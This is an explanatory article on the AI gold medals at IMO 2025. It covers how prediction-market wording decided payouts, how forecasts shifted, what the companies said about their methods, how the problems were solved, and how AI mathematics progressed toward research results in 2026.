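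Traders who bought "yes" after reading only the opening sentence of the published rules predicted the event correctly but lost their money because of a later clause. Some traders had noticed the clause's effect before the contest. When one Manifold user pointed out that real-money markets stood at 30% while Manifold stood at 70%, another replied that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which was trading at 30 cents in spring 2025, named the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets as verifiers. Its 30% price and Manifold's 70% were therefore forecasts of different events.

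Polymarket used the same source clause in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, which runs until 31 December 2026. Traders were paying 82 cents for "yes" before that year's contest. IMO graders gave RedNote a perfect score, but this would settle the market only if one of the two named sources recognised the win.

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required a model that at least some outsiders could use before the competition. Its creator resolved it to no on 29 July, citing tests by MathArena, which evaluates AI models on new competition problems. No public model came close to gold in those tests.

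A trader objected that a new paper had reported gold-level results from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public Google model, with careful prompting. The market's creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times, and that once the solutions are online, a prompter can pass on knowledge of them without meaning to. The creator then said that if the same prompts took the same models to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems, every "yes" bettor would be paid twice what they would have won. Traders on a similar Manifold question, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, also gave prompted public models little chance of counting, with the price at 6% after the contest.

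Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts without trading, asked when an AI would reach gold on the latest IMO at the time. The question also had an open-source condition that, read strictly, could exclude both companies' models. A $500 private bet with Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, used the Metaculus terms without this condition. Vassar's opponent, who bet that an AI would win gold by 2026, wanted a closed model to count. They agreed that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz would settle any disagreement. On those terms Vassar lost in July 2025, though there is no public record of a ruling or payment.

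| Bet or question | Wording that mattered | Price of yes before 19 July 2025 | How the 2025 golds fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Built before the IMO; human time limit | Not traded | Yes |
| Manifold, any IMO by end of 2025 | Either man acknowledges success | About 40% | Yes |
| Manifold, IMO 2025 only | Human time limit; reported by 20 August | 44% | Met the conditions |
| Manifold, public model | Outsiders could already use the AI | Not known | No |
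| Polymarket | Grand Challenge or AIMO demonstrates the win | Not known | Last trades at 0.1% |
| Kalshi | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets verify | 30% in spring | Fell short without that verification |
| Metaculus | Most recent IMO; open-source condition | Median date, not a price | Fell short if read strictly |
| Vassar's $500 bet | Metaculus terms without open source | Not traded | Met the conditions |

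### How well forecasters did

In July 2021, the median forecast on Metaculus put the first AI gold in 2043. The median moved to 2029 by July 2022, 2028 by July 2023 and 2026 by July 2024. Compared with the 2025 result, the forecast was 18 years too late in 2021 and one year too late in 2024, with most of the correction coming between July 2021 and July 2022. The question's open-source condition may have made the forecast dates somewhat later, but it can hardly account for 18 years.

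Manifold's price had fallen from 85% to 40% by just before Wei's post, when OpenAI's model had already written its proofs. The traders who held out at the higher price forecast the result better than those who set the last one, contrary to the expectation that prices improve as an event approaches.

Traders had reasons to doubt that an AI would win gold. Language models had done well on problems with a single numerical answer, but leading models scored below 5% when researchers tested them on the proofs in the March 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps select the American IMO team. A trader soon reported a score of about 25% for Gemini 2.5, which was still far from gold. Others doubted that DeepMind's AlphaProof could cut its solving time from days to 4.5 hours, or that it could solve combinatorics problems. This evidence was sound for public models but much weaker for unreleased ones.

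Some people on LessWrong said the result was no surprise. One called it obvious to "anyone paying attention", and another answered by pointing to the 40% price. The first commenter had bought "yes" at about 20%, so this was more than hindsight. A third participant pointed out that many forecasts had asked only whether an AI would win gold, without separating a formal prover like AlphaProof from a language model writing ordinary prose. Several Manifold traders had been betting on AlphaProof, so some who collected on "yes" had expected a different kind of system to win.

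In 2021, Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within the week by looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He attributed his first reaction to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. He thought this habit and a wish to stay consistent had also lowered his final estimate, but he did not consider them the main explanation. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he judged that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

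Wei's forecast had been further off. In 2021 his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, asked him to predict how AI would do by July 2025 on MATH, a benchmark of short-answer competition problems much easier than the IMO's. Wei predicted a score of 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

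## What the five solved problems showed about general reasoning

OpenAI said it had reached gold with general methods rather than ones designed for olympiads. If so, the same methods might improve AI at other work that is hard to grade, which would matter far more than a contest score.

### What the companies said about their methods

Wei credited the result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling". In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and strengthen the behaviour that earns high scores. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a 2025 collection of statements and reactions, quotes Jerry Tworek, a research executive at OpenAI, as saying the company did "very little IMO-specific work" and used no evaluation harness, which is extra software wrapped around a model for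 a test. The model worked for hours without tools or the internet. Brown contrasted those hours with the seconds that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, spent thinking.

Other remarks by the team narrow the claim. The techniques may have been general, but Brown said the company had collected and curated high-quality mathematical data and trained on it. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he added that the team had scaled up parallel computing, with "a multi-agent component" that he would not describe in detail.

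In a Lean forum thread that Asher started (*OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, 2025), Andy Jiang argued that general training techniques can produce a specialised model. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned by a general method but could only play Go. A paper on OpenAI's methods would have persuaded him, but OpenAI published the proofs without one.

The team was also proud of how the model handled problem 6. Sheryl Hsu, the third member, said that they "threw a lot of compute" at it and that the model eventually replied "No answer". Wei told Scientific American (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that a model knowing what it doesn't know had been an early sign of progress. Earlier models tended to produce convincing but wrong proofs, which mathematicians then had to check for errors. The evidence for this improvement comes from OpenAI's own account of one problem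 and some internal testing, and Brown said only that the model admitted ignorance "at least more frequently".

Google made a weaker claim to generality than OpenAI and was more open about its preparation. Besides the hints and the collection of solutions, Luong and Lockhart described new reinforcement learning techniques that used more theorem-proving data. They also thanked about fifty experts for providing data and evaluations. Neither company disclosed the size of its model or the contents of its training data.

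In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis and the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that there was little reason to accept without evidence that unknown techniques would generalise. Marcus wrote separately that people were assuming OpenAI's model was far more general than DeepMind's 2024 system, although nobody had yet seen direct evidence of it. He was right about the evidence, because both announcements reported results only in mathematics.

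Davis and Marcus thought the odd prose of OpenAI's proofs was a reason for doubt, since it suggested that the model was not a standard language model with the usual range. On problem 2, a geometry problem, OpenAI's model wrote more than 300 lines of algebra, while Google's model gave a classical geometric proof. Wei instead attributed the prose to a small team that had not spent much effort on readability. Brown said the team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but posted the originals for transparency.

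### Greg Burnham's case that the contest taught little

Before the contest, Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for the research organisation Epoch AI, set out which results he would consider newsworthy. In his forecast (Epoch AI, 2025), he gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, but only a 5% chance that one would produce a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest two. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly by grinding through problems that needed little creativity. He cared about creativity because it would suggest that AI could go well beyond its training examples.

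In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (7 August 2025), Burnham argued that the 2025 problems gave the models little chance to show anything new. He relied on the MOHS scale, Evan Chen's subjective difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, on which 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | MOHS | Burnham's view of the AI proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Long algebra in place of a geometric insight |
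| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Same straightforward route as people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Same straightforward route as people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Same straightforward route as people take |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

Since 2000, only one other IMO had five problems rated 25 or lower in difficulty, and only two other problems were rated 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range in which Burnham would have learned most from a success.

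His argument has two weaknesses. First, the ratings measure difficulty for people, and no public model solved problem 1, the easiest for people, in the main independent test. A low rating therefore does not show that AI could already solve a problem. Second, language models did solve problem 3, which was part of the outcome he had given a 5% chance. He had written beforehand that this would be at least a leap forward in proof-writing. The problem turned out to be unusually easy for its position, with more than 15% of contestants solving it, so he had good reason to be less impressed. But he also admitted that he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

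People inside the companies were surprised too. According to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025), Luong had told Google executives to expect bronze or silver. Brown recalled that two months before the contest, a colleague at OpenAI had put the chance of gold below one in three.

Burnham conceded that the models' reliability was a real achievement. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

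### Problem 1 and the missing picture

Problem 1 concerns a triangle of dots at the points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers, a + b ≤ n + 1, and n is any whole number from 3 upwards. A line is sunny if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. Contestants had to find how many lines could be sunny when n different lines cover all the dots. For every n, the possible numbers are 0, 1 and 3.

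Most of the solution comes from noticing that, when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The three sides contain 3n − 3 dots, and a line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n of these dots, which is fewer than 3n − 3 when n is at least 4.

Now remove that side line and the dots on it. This leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape and n − 1 lines. The removed line was not sunny, so the number of sunny lines stays the same. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3, with only six dots:

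- The lines x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3 cover the dots with no sunny lines.
- The lines x = 1, y = 1 and y = x cover them with one.
- The lines y = x, x + 2y = 5 and 2x + y = 5 cover them with three.

Exactly two sunny lines cannot work. A sunny line covers at most two of the six dots, so the third line must cover at least two. The dots it leaves always include three where every pair lies on a line parallel to a side. A sunny line can cover only one of those three, so two sunny lines miss at least one.

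Chen's solution explains the removal step in one sentence, while the OpenAI and Google models used paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspected that the models lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle, and needed extra thinking time to find an algebraic argument instead. The length of the proofs is weak evidence for this, since training a model to satisfy strict markers may also make its proofs longer. The public models' failure on such an easy problem is better evidence.

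### Why problem 6 defeated the models

In Problem 6, contestants must find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112. The obvious arrangement, which leaves the squares on a diagonal uncovered and fills the rest of each row with strips, takes 4,048 tiles.

A 4 × 4 grid shows where the saving comes from. The diagonal arrangement needs six tiles. Five are enough if the uncovered squares are instead in column 2 of the first row, column 4 of the second, column 1 of the third and column 3 of the fourth, because a 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle with four two-square tiles around it. The full solution uses the same idea with 45 in place of 2, because 2025 is 45². It has 44² = 1,936 large square tiles in the interior and 176 smaller ones around the edge.

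Contestants then had to prove that no arrangement does better. In one proof, the positions of the uncovered squares give a reordering of the numbers 1 to 2025. Any such reordering contains a rising sequence and a falling sequence whose lengths multiply to at least 2025, so the two lengths add up to at least 90. The proof then shows that the number of tiles is at least 2025 plus this sum minus 3, so at least 2,112 tiles are needed.

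*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) includes a failed attempt by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model tried to prove that the minimum was 4,048. Its proof assumed that every tile lies either entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. The middle tile in the 4 × 4 example contradicts this assumption, because it is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third.

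Wei said that combinatorics problems often need leaps of insight, whereas the models were better at problems that break into many small steps. The failed proof fits his description of combinatorics, because without the idea of staggering the uncovered squares, careful reasoning only improves the argument for a wrong answer.

### How close public models could get

MathArena, the group whose tests settled one of the Manifold markets, tried public models on the same six problems. In the procedure described in *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), each model gave four answers per problem, and two expert graders independently marked the anonymised answers using a scheme they had written. For the IMO, the model wrote 32 drafts for each answer and chose one by comparing them in a knockout.

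Even with this selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models released before the contest, averaged 31.6%, or about 13 points, well short of bronze. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August without the new method, scored 38.1%, or 16 points. Still, Burnham reported that Gemini solved problem 3 in at least one of its four tries and came close on problems 4 and 5. Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that none of the public models produced a completely correct solution, but Burnham's account is more detailed.

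Huang and Yang got much more out of the same model by adding repeated checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning per query, which they considered too few for a typical IMO problem. Their software therefore split the work into stages:

1. The model writes a solution, then gets a second query in which to improve it.
2. A new prompt tells the model to act as a strict grader and list every error and gap.
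3. The model revises the solution, and the grading starts again.
4. The software accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times.

Gemini solved the first five problems with this procedure. At first the researchers hinted that it should use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. They later got proofs without the hints, using more computation. Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved the first five with the same software, and all three models failed on problem 6.

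The researchers did not run the tests under exam conditions. They knew the problems beforehand, checked the proofs themselves and did not say how many runs each proof had taken. However, MathArena ran their published code on a university contest held after the code's release, and Gemini's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to 3rd among 434 human participants.

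OpenAI therefore did not need a new training method to produce these five proofs with a mid-2025 model, though it may have found one. If Tworek was right that there was no harness, OpenAI's model handled the checking itself, while Huang and Yang needed software to organise it. The undisclosed multi-agent component makes that difference harder to judge.

### Whether proofs are hard to verify

OpenAI claimed more broadly that it had improved reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Every answer on the AIME, an American contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly and developers can easily reward a model for getting it right. But IMO proofs run to several pages, and Brown said they "take experts hours to grade".

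Critics replied that mathematics was a strange example because a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by a computer, which is impossible for a business plan or an essay. Training might have succeeded by exploiting this property, in which case the method would not carry over to tasks without it.

The translation is a serious obstacle in practice. Jason Rute, a participant in Asher's thread, pointed out that it is notoriously difficult to check automatically whether a formal version matches the original. Balunovic and colleagues used human judges because they considered large-scale automatic marking of proofs an unsolved problem.

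Wei conceded part of the critics' point when he told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than they can about poetry. Burnham likewise placed proofs in a middle ground, where no program can judge them but experts have well-developed standards. Success on proofs makes it more plausible that the method would work on other tasks where experts agree, but provides little evidence about tasks where they don't.

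A released model that used the method could have tested this, but OpenAI does not appear to have said which released model, if any, does. Hsu said that the method was not in GPT-5 and that colleagues were applying it beyond mathematics. Tworek expected it in a later model, "probably end of year thing". Several companies' models reportedly got perfect scores on the 2026 problems, but those scores do not show whose method the models used.

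### From olympiad problems to research

Kevin Buzzard doubted that a machine able to solve IMO problems would be useful in research. He recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own gold medal, he was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". He called it a big open question whether AI would progress from school techniques to modern research ideas.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was impressed by the gold medals but noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In a comment that Willison reposted on 21 July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was "clearly on the horizon", and answered, "Obviously not."

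Wei largely agreed about how far olympiad problems are from mathematical research. He estimated that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours of work, a thousand times as long as an olympiad problem. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, were "still very far away".

AI covered much of that distance within sixteen months. In June 2026 the First Proof project gave four publicly available AI systems ten research problems. The mathematicians who set the problems had solved them but not yet published the solutions. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that 30 mathematicians vetted the answers. A system from ETH Zurich did best, solving six problems. It used a panel of models from three companies to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro came third without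 such help. Three problems remained unsolved by any of the systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought these tended to be further from anything in the existing literature.

Larger results followed in the autumn. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. Mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves. Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that the company released 722 papers with AI-created solutions in one day. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

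Litt's answer now looks badly timed, but he had denied only that the gold medal clearly showed such a proof was near. He also wrote that some or all of the obstacles, such as long-term planning and unclear rewards, might be solved soon. The answer to Buzzard's question is clearer, since AI did progress from school mathematics to research.

These successes show that progress continued after July 2025, but not what OpenAI's model could do at the time. Later systems had different training and often far more computing power. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, the Navier–Stokes effort took 880,000 agent-hours, compared with nine hours of exam time in 2025. The little direct evidence about the 2025 model's research ability is unfavourable. Brown gave it a problem that a Stanford mathematician had been sending him for about a year, and the model failed to solve it but recognised that it had failed.

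In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the race itself in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that, for mathematicians, solving a problem is a proxy for understanding it. This objection applies even to correct proofs, because a computer can confirm a proof that no mathematician has learned anything from.
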